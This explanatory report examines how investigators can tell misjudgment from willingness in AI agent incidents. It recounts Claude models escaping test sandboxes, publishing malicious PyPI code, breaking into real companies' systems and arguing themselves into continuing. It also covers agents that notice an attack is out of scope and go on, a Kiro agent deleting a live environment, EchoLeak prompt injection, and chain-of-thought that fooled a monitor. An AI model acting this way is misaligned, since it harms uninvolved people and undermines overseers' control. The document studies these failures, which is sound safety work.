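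Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that OpenAI's agents could not be controlled. Researchers quoted in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) doubt that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents. In September, two months after the attack, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI caught this, which is a point in favour of monitoring, but only after the agent had found a way out.

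The laboratory is still responsible, because it chose how to train the agent and because relying on the agent's restraint is a decision about deployment. AISI made such a decision when it assumed that models with safety training did not need to be told to leave real people alone.

### Who could have prevented it, and what happens next time

The two sides are often answering different questions. Nguyen and colleagues and Singh ask who could have prevented an incident and had a duty to do so. Researchers who study willingness and judgment ask what the model will do next time, perhaps in a setting that nobody has tested. Two laboratories that both leave the network open deserve the same criticism, even if one happened to be running a more careful model. But a customer choosing between those models would care very much about the difference. Every customer who uses a released model gets its inclinations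 but not the laboratory's open network, though a customer's own settings can change how those inclinations show up.

A label that clarifies who is responsible for an incident can be useless for predicting how often an agent will cross limits. "Delegated discretion" makes clear that whoever deploys an agent must enforce its limits, but the label applies to every agent, so it can't be used to predict that Mythos 5 will cross a limit more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's comparison of the models helps with that prediction but doesn't establish who should have blocked the agents' access to real people. "Misaligned" can be useless for both purposes if a company uses it without stating what the agent does and under what conditions.

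To judge a company's claim that it could not have foreseen an incident, investigators need to know how the model tended to behave and which employees had seen it behave that way. No outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack has published both. OpenAI says it examined why its safeguards failed, with advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike. The independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research covered the agents' behaviour but not how effective the safeguards were. The timeline by Nguyen and colleagues covers OpenAI's decisions but cannot show how the same agents would have behaved in a closed network or with clearer instructions. Singh wants companies to record the evidence and reasons behind every restart. Such a record for July 7 would help establish whether OpenAI's staff had understood what the agents were doing and accepted the risk, or had only repaired a broken server.

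## Whether experiments can tell misjudgment from willingness

An investigator who has both the transcript and the model can test an explanation for an incident by resampling. Wijk and colleagues could not do this for the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic did it for break-ins by its own models, and the results led the company to change its explanation.

### One set of incidents, two explanations

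Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt had wrongly said there was no internet access, so Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable for the models to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. It was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

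A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment failures to the operational one. The full study, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, calls them biased reasoning and recklessness. Recklessness here means continuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic still believes that properly isolated test machines would have prevented the incidents.

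The basic facts of the three incidents were already known in July, so the change came mostly from better evidence about causes. At the time, Anthropic relied on chains of thought in which the models regularly called the internet a simulation. It now regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The models' stated reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not.

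### What the models did

Each model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. The prompts did not say which systems were in scope, and the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Mythos 5 read in a document that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which people install most Python software. Registering required an email address, and Mythos 5 thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. It eventually found a free email provider and published the package. Fifteen outside systems ran the code. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

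Claude Opus 4.7 could not find its flag, so it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model scanned neighbouring addresses and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

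The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic has not rerun this model and considers the case less worrying than the others because the model tried so often to stop. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

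### Whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet

If Mythos 5 had been unable to tell a real website from a simulated one, the attack would look like an ordinary lack of ability. To test this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its chain of thought only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question in the remaining 27%.

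The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates its bias. The fresh copies had to answer a question that nobody asked during the incident. They also saw each output without the preceding context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would have had good reason to doubt that a realistic-looking page was real.

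A calculation with invented numbers shows how much doubt the prompt could justify. Suppose each output is four times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After one output, a reader with no prior opinion should put the chance that the system is real at 80%. A reader who trusts the prompt and starts at 1% should go up only to about 4%, but should reach 72% after four such outputs and more than 99.9% after ten. In practice the probability should rise more slowly, because a good simulation would get many details right at once and the outputs are therefore not fully independent. Even so, the prompt is a much better reason to doubt that the system is real at the first signs than after more than a thousand actions. A cleaner experiment would keep the prompt and remove only the model's own earlier work.

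Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the PyPI plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. Throughout this period, the model was gathering evidence that the internet was real, so an impartial reader would have thought real effects increasingly likely.

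The early answers suggest willingness, because the model would usually concede the danger at about the time it chose the plan. The later answers suggest misjudgment. Compaction also changed the answers. The figure fell after the first compaction, then jumped back to about 40% after the second. The jump fits the idea that the model's accumulated reasoning had been holding its estimate down, but the earlier fall does not.

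A model's answers to inserted questions are only a rough guide to what it took into account while working. Anthropic found that asking "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from asking a pointed question about the internet. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when it was told that the operators would not read its answers (27% of answers, against 13% otherwise).

### Stronger evidence and unambiguous evidence

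In the resampling experiments, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to the PyPI plan and added clearer signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The model's reasoning then mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Its behaviour barely changed, and it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

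This looks like willingness, since the model noticed the danger and went on, but some of the unchanged behaviour could come from misjudging the consequences. A model can accept that a server may be real and still wrongly think that using it will hurt nobody. The new evidence had much less effect on what Mythos 5 said about harm. Across this restart point and an earlier one, it said its actions might affect real people or systems in 17% of reruns with the evidence and 10% without it, and the error bars overlap.

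Anthropic then added one line to a tool output to tell the model that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Uploads by the original route fell to zero, although in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. The added line gave the model a fact but did not prohibit the upload, so by the what-if test the original plan was a judgment failure.

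The two results are compatible if the agent has a threshold for risk. Let *p* be the probability that the agent assigns to harming someone real, and *t* the highest probability at which it will still go ahead. An honest mistake makes *p* too low for the evidence, while recklessness makes *t* too high. On this reading, Mythos 5 had a very high *t*, and the certificates raised *p* but left it below *t*, while the unambiguous line raised it above *t*. A careful agent would have stopped much earlier, because even a modest chance of attacking a stranger is reason enough to ask or give up.

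Willingness, defined as acting when the facts and limits are plain, covers only cases where *p* is close to 1. It leaves out an agent that knowingly takes a 10% or 50% chance of doing serious harm. Mythos 5 might score low on willingness in this strict sense and still be dangerous whenever it is unsure, which could be often on the open internet.

Anthropic lists several limits to these experiments. Edited transcripts and simulated tool outputs can't fully reproduce the original environment. Each rerun also begins in the middle of the misbehaviour, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern already in the transcript. Language models graded most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single rate.

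### The effect of momentum

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. To test this, researchers inserted a user message at different points before a harmful action, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this reminder came immediately before the action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% with one of its own turns in between, 45% with two and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model transcripts.

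The message was a rule about scope, so it tests obedience more directly than it tests whether the model had misread the facts. In the compaction experiments, agents broke rules that had dropped out of the summary, whereas Mythos 5 still had the reminder in its context three turns later but went ahead in most reruns.

This makes the what-if test less reliable. An investigator who places a correction immediately before the harmful action may conclude that the agent only needed to be told, while another who places the same words three turns earlier may conclude that it was willing to ignore them. Ordinary use is usually closer to the second case, because users normally state limits at the start of a job. It is therefore more useful to measure how quickly the correction wears off over successive turns. Anthropic measured this for only three turns, and the PyPI run lasted 1,881 actions.

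### Opus 4.7 and permission

When questioned during the attack, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the target company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the company's system. It said the organisers had probably arranged the access with the company, since the site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name.

The resampling results fit that account. In unmodified reruns, the model interacted with the real site 69% of the time. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the rate was 67%. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A firm note from the operator lowered it to zero.

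Misjudgment explains this better than it explains Mythos 5's behaviour, because Opus 4.7 changed course when it received evidence on the exact point it had got wrong. But telling an agent that it has no permission also works as an order, so an agent that believed it had permission and one that never cared about permission could both stop at the banner. A more informative test would give the model a bare fact, such as that the company had never heard of the exercise, and leave it to work out what followed.

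The model was also less sure of its permission than its yes-or-no answers imply. When Anthropic asked it to divide its confidence between three explanations, it gave an average of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. It raised the question of ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. Opus 4.7 was wrong about its permission, but it was also reckless to continue without checking, given that it put the chance of attacking an unrelated company at about one in four.

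When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 always conceded that the authorisation did not cover one. These concessions add little evidence, because the question practically gives the answer. Replit's agent confessed just as readily when Lemkin pressed it.

### The research model that stopped

The research model's decision to back off was less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94% of the time. If the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

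Whether the model concluded that the company was real made a large difference to whether it backed off. It never backed off when researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and always did when they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. It backed off 14% of the time after a neutral opening, so interrupting its reasoning may have some effect by itself. The statement also gave the model the conclusion directly, which is a stronger intervention than showing it evidence.

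The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Fresh copies of the model read 66% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. The error was therefore a stable tendency, though weaker than in Mythos 5, which had hardly investigated at all.

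Part of the problem was that the model had no way to quit. In another experiment, the instructions offered a command for ending a broken task without penalty. When the model was restarted at the point where it discovered that its target was gone, it used the command within four turns every time. When it was restarted in the middle of its deliberation about the internet, it used the command within ten turns in 40% of reruns. The model was not set on attacking anyone, since it was this ready to give up. But when it had clear evidence that its surroundings were real and no command for quitting, it left the real systems alone and always began looking for other targets that might be simulated.

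### Misreadings that keep the task alive

Mythos 5 and the research model kept making errors that allowed them to continue. A motivated misreading occurs when an agent's *p* falls because a realistic *p* would be above *t* and the agent would have to stop. Neither "misjudgment" nor "willingness" describes this well, because the agent can read the same evidence correctly when nothing depends on it, but it also does not plainly accept that it is doing harm and go ahead.

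One experiment shows *p* falling when the model is challenged. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real-world harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. Asked to justify continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence, only a reminder of what the 5% implied.

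The research model erred in a similar direction. When asked whether it would continue if the target were known for certain to be real, it answered no in 225 of 300 cases. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. Unlike Mythos 5, it always acknowledged at least some bias when asked.

Anthropic looked for signs that the models privately "knew better" by again translating their internal activity into text with a tool called a natural language autoencoder. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation at 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. However, the tool can make things up, and the 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate for a model that really was in a simulation. The tool also described some of the model's answers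 as "building a justification for continuing", which Anthropic notes could simply mean that the model was writing an argument for continuing at that moment. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive by themselves, and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Researchers could test directly for a motivated misreading by holding the evidence and context fixed and changing only what the agent stands to lose. One version of the task would be solvable without the internet, and the other only if the internet were fake. If the agent called the internet fake much more often in the second version, its interest in finishing would be influencing its reading. Showing outputs in isolation is a similar test, but it removes the context as well as the stake.

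Better information reliably fixes an honest mistake, but an agent with a motivated misreading can explain away anything short of an unambiguous statement. Its written reasoning will also look innocent, which is how the misreading got past both the July review and the monitor.

### Outside checks

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own experiments on the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a summary written just before it submitted the code. They edited the summary in up to 16 places to suggest or state that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Everything after the restart was simulated.

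With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue its task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that a single unambiguous line stopped the PyPI plan. By the what-if test, Anthropic's result indicates misjudgment and the institute's indicates willingness, in the same model. Momentum may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output, and the model had not yet committed to the plan. The institute's facts were in a summary of past work, the model was about to submit its code, and it then had up to 50 turns to return to its plan.

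A correct answer to a direct question also doesn't show that the model used that knowledge while it worked. Only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in Järviniemi and colleagues' tests. In many attacks, the model may have neither held a false belief about such harm nor decided to cause it, because it never considered the possibility. Investigators could reasonably call that negligence, which is closer to recklessness than to a misreading.

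The researchers also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument about the maintainer. In one, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 made these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as a sign of motivated reasoning. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because the maintainer was real and reviewers are less likely to notice bad arguments for a true conclusion.

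The institute shared its findings with Anthropic during the work, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day in October. A more independent check of Anthropic's four incidents should come from METR, whose agreement gives it access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. METR had apparently published no findings on them by November. In its pre-release test of Mythos 5, METR (2026) saw the model occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions and prioritise information poorly in difficult tasks, so some of the model's bad judgment may be ordinary.

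### Newer models in similar situations

Both organisations built simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same things. Anthropic's hacking task could not be solved within the stated scope. "Severe harm" in that task includes faking an identity, planting malicious code and breaking into a third party's system. Anthropic's sandbox test gave models ordinary software and data work that they could not finish without probing or crossing a boundary. The institute's 100 scenarios measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

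| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's hacking task | Attempts to leave the sandbox | Malicious code sent in the institute's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

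Mythos 5 was far worse than the others in both hacking tests. By Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try. Among other companies' models, Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra sent malicious code in 32% of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

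That problem affects all the simulations to some degree. In Anthropic's hacking task, no model did severe harm while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. Neither was real, so the models were right. The task therefore measures what a model does when it thinks nobody real is involved, and gives little evidence of how often a model would wrongly think so on the real internet. Anthropic's rates are probably also higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

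The lower rates for newer models may be misleading for the opposite reason. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and that later Anthropic models considered this much more often. Those models may have improved, or they may have become better at detecting tests.

Anthropic also placed the newer models in the real transcripts for one turn at a time. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of reruns, while Mythos 5.1 held back in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, and Mythos 5 held back in about 38% of reruns. In this second case, each model was continuing another model's work, and it may have acted differently if it had done the task from the start.

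### The search for a cause in training

If training had rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common as training went on. Anthropic searched training records and found mild versions in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. In the most common kind, the model broke a rule, reasoning that the tests would not check it. Excuses that the situation wasn't real made up only 0.5% of the flagged cases.

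A narrower search covered computer-use tasks, many of them broken, in which models justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website was simulated. In one case, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The rate of such behavior fell from about 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training, but the early rate was well above that of every other version tested. Anthropic suggests that models may learn to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. It did not find a single root cause.

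Biased reasoning also can't explain all of Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic scored its models for bias on 12 scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while older models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8, were more biased, averaging about 4.5 to 5.9. Yet the older models tested in the hacking task did severe harm only about a quarter to half as often as Mythos 5. The two tests used different scenarios, but the comparison suggests that something besides bias, such as greater persistence or a higher tolerance for risk, made Mythos 5 more dangerous.

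Rewarding the wrong behaviour can produce such a model. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's reward-hacking version of Opus 4.8 carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. This shows that reward hacking can cause such attacks, but not that it caused the ones by Mythos 5.

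Anthropic has more direct evidence about the effect of training it left out. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few environments that set impossible tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure, and another version without them. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these environments averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now says that leaving the environments out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misalignment. Training also penalized the released version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, which could have made it less likely to check whether its targets were real.

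## Whether root-cause methods carry over to agents

Anthropic looked for a root cause of Claude Mythos 5's behaviour and found no single cause. Investigators of plane crashes and hospital errors have argued for decades about whether accidents usually have one. They also have to decide whether a pilot or nurse misunderstood a situation or knowingly broke a rule, and much the same question arises with agents. Their methods were designed for humans, but have had far more use than any made for AI.

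### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason set out the best-known classification, based on what the person intended, in *Human Error* (1990). In a slip, someone has a good plan but carries it out wrongly, for example by reaching for the wrong switch. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as a skipped step. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan doesn't suit the situation. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe practice. Most people who commit violations don't want to cause harm, and Reason treated sabotage separately.

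Agent incidents can look like any of these:

| Reason's type | What goes wrong | An agent incident that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Good plan, wrong execution | GPT-5.6 tried to overwrite a variable and wiped a home directory |
| Lapse | A forgotten step or instruction | OpenClaw deleted emails after compaction had apparently removed the order to wait |
| Mistake | A plan that does not suit the situation | Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it said it was authorised to access |
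| Violation | A deliberate departure from a rule | An agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and continued |

"Judgment failure" describes lapses and mistakes quite well, but they need different fixes. Repeating the instruction helps with a lapse, while a mistake requires better information about the situation. Neither fix helps much with a slip. If an agent never meant to touch the home directory, telling it that the directory is valuable won't help, but a preview of what its command will delete could save the files. Slips also don't fit properly in the decomposition into *w* and *m*, because the agent can read its situation correctly and still type the wrong command.

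Safety researchers also distinguish violations that have become routine from those people commit because they see no other way to do the job. The agent in the last row gave both reasons, writing that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same. If a human worker gave these reasons, an investigator would closely examine whoever had set the task.

### Blame and the substitution test

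Reason also popularised the substitution test. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of similar training and experience who knows only what the person knew at the time. If the replacement would probably have done the same, blaming the individual achieves little, because the next person in the job is likely to repeat the error. In practice, investigators often ask a few colleagues whether they would have done the same, but those colleagues already know the outcome and may overrate their own caution.

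"Just culture" is a related approach to how an organisation should respond. In the version David Marx developed for American healthcare, managers console a person who made an honest error and fix whatever made it easy to make. They coach a person who engaged in at-risk behaviour, which means the person didn't recognise the risk or wrongly believed it was justified. They reserve discipline for recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This is meant to encourage staff to report errors, which they are unlikely to do if they expect to be punished for honest ones.

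At-risk behaviour is a useful category for agents because it covers cases that fit neither "misjudgment" nor "willingness". When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to justify continuing, the model often withdrew its admission that it might do real harm. That looks more like wrongly believing the risk was justified than consciously disregarding it. An incident that is reckless in Anthropic's looser sense can therefore count as only at-risk behaviour under Marx's definition.

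The remedy for at-risk behaviour carries over too. Managers are supposed to remove the incentives that make shortcuts attractive, and an agent's incentives include the rewards it received in training. Consoling or disciplining an agent makes no obvious sense. But companies and the engineers who run agents can fear punishment, so the original reason for a just culture still applies to whoever has to report the incident.

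### Four levels of causes

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) puts Reason's types into a larger scheme. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann based it on Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. HFACS has four levels. The lowest is unsafe acts, which include both errors and violations. Above it are preconditions such as fatigue, then unsafe supervision, then organisational influences.

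Suppose a tired pilot lands too fast and runs off the runway. The pilot's choice of speed is the unsafe act, and tiredness is a precondition. A manager's decision to schedule too many flights in a row is unsafe supervision, and the airline's staffing cuts are an organisational influence. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes how analysts start with the unsafe act and work upwards through 18 categories, then choose fixes for each condition they found.

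Such a scheme is of limited use if two analysts code the same accident differently, and studies disagree about how often they do. For *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) had 125 safety professionals classify 95 causes from real accidents, five for each of the 19 categories in their version. They concluded that HFACS is reliable, both between coders and when the same person codes twice. But the participants came from two-day HFACS training workshops, and Wiegmann and Shappell both co-wrote the paper. The study also gave every category the same number of causes, whereas some categories are much more common than others in a real set of accidents.

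*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports a worse result from military air traffic control. Both controllers and human factors specialists showed low agreement on the categories when they coded incidents. Olsen and Shorrock had earlier found poor agreement with a version of HFACS adapted for the Australian Defence Force. But Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed the published studies and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement. Training may explain part of the conflict. Ergai and colleagues found that training, the number of causes people had to code, and how closely they followed the original framework all affected reliability.

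Even a high agreement score, such as a high Cohen's kappa, would not show that coders agree on what happened if someone else had already written out the causes. In most of these studies, coders only had to sort causes that an investigator had identified. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, point out that earlier tests of the US military's version had people working alone from summaries or partial information, whereas after a real accident a team gathers and analyses a large amount of evidence before coding anything. With agents, much of the disagreement comes before coding, when people are working out what happened. Two people may agree that "misread its permission" is an error and "ignored its permission" a violation, yet disagree about which one happened.

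### The trouble with "the" root cause

Root-cause analysis is a loose family of techniques for tracing how and why an incident happened. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) argues that hospitals borrowed it from industry without enough attention to what had made it work there. The researchers still think it has value, but their criticisms include the search for one basic cause, poor investigations, weak fixes and political interference. A team may stop once it reaches a cause that suits everybody, and leave out causes that the organisation cannot or does not want to address.

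*The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a later review of investigations in community mental health services, makes a related criticism of the term "root cause". The term suggests that a single cause started a linear chain of events, but investigators rarely find one in mental health services.

Root-cause analyses also often produce weak recommendations. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites research by Kellogg and colleagues, who found that these analyses rarely led to a redesigned process and most often led to more training and reminders of existing policy. The closest equivalent for an agent is another sentence in its system prompt. OpenAI's experiments with its customer setup suggest that this can work far better on an agent than a memo does on hospital staff. It can also fail completely if compaction removes the sentence.

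Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, abandoned the search for a root cause. In her approach, accidents happen because a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Each one gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of whatever it controls. If that model is wrong, the controller can take a harmful action that would have been sensible had the model been right. An accident can also happen when every part works as designed, because nobody considered how the parts would work together.

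An investigator using her method first identifies the limit that should have prevented the loss, then maps the controllers, meaning the people or systems that were supposed to enforce it. For each controller, the investigator establishes its responsibilities, what it did, what information it had and why its action made sense at the time. The analysis ends by listing the inadequate controls without ranking them by blame.

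This suits agents in that an investigator can treat an agent as a controller with a faulty model of its surroundings without settling whether it has intentions. But the method does not produce rates, so it cannot show whether a new agent misreads its surroundings more often than an old one. A long list of weak controls can also make it harder to see that one mattered far more than the rest.

### A framework made for agents

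Ezell and colleagues adapted these ideas to AI. Like HFACS, their framework describes a chain of causes, with the agent's cognitive errors closest to the incident. Those errors arise from system factors and contextual factors. System factors stay the same wherever the agent works: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that handles the model's inputs and outputs. Contextual factors are specific to a task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more access than the task needs, or a web page with false information.

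The framework's practical strength is that it links each kind of cause to the records that would help an investigator find it:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation and change logs | Yes | | |
| User's prompts, web pages and other outside information | | Yes | |
| Tool versions, access requirements, state and errors | | Yes | |
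| Model's reasoning, responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact settings and access to the model, mainly for reruns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row seems too narrow. The user's prompts are relevant to cognitive errors too, because an investigator can't tell whether an agent misread an instruction without seeing it. Ezell and colleagues do say that reconstructing an incident requires the model's complete inputs.

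They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The scaffolding's failure to filter the instructions was a system factor, and the email in the inbox was a contextual one. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or that it recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

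HFACS would separate these two possibilities, because the first is an error and the second is close to a violation. Ezell and colleagues class both as cognitive errors, a term they use to include any failure to perform the intended task, even an agent's attempt to manipulate a user into a purchase. Their framework is therefore better at identifying what to fix around an agent than at distinguishing misjudgment from willingness.

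Records also have to be kept until someone discovers the incident. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 when the evidence was in its own test records. If the same thing had happened undetected in an ordinary customer's session, the default retention period would have ended months before the discovery.

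On 28 July 2026 METR published its own proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it, investigators should answer two sets of questions. One set concerns the behaviour itself:

- which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active
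- how the agent's reasoning changed over the course of the incident
- whether it tried to deceive people or colluded with other copies
- whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances

The other set concerns causes. METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. To find out, outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they could also retrain a model without parts of that data and see what changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

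Parts of this list go well beyond the older methods, because no crash investigator could test whether a pilot would have done something worse on another day. But METR already assumes a propensity and a misalignment in its title. An investigator should first check whether the agent understood what it was doing, or they could end up writing a long explanation of the agent's "motives" for a lapse. METR's own inquiry into the Hugging Face attack covered much of the first set but, under its agreement with OpenAI, very little of the second.

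### The Kiro outage, worked through twice

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to a Financial Times report described in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent decided it was best to delete the environment and rebuild it. This caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China.

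The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off, which suggests that the agent got around a working control. The Financial Times account, in which the check did not apply, seems more likely because Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access afterwards.

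Under HFACS, the public facts sort roughly as follows:

| Level | Kiro outage | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Kiro deleted the environment, and an engineer let it work unsupervised | Whether Kiro had recognised that customers relied on it |
| Preconditions | The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro inherited them | What Kiro could see of the environment and its users |
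| Unsafe supervision | Nobody had to give a second approval | Who allowed this, and whether they had considered agents |
| Organisational influences | AWS gave its AI tools an operator's permissions | Why AWS chose this policy |

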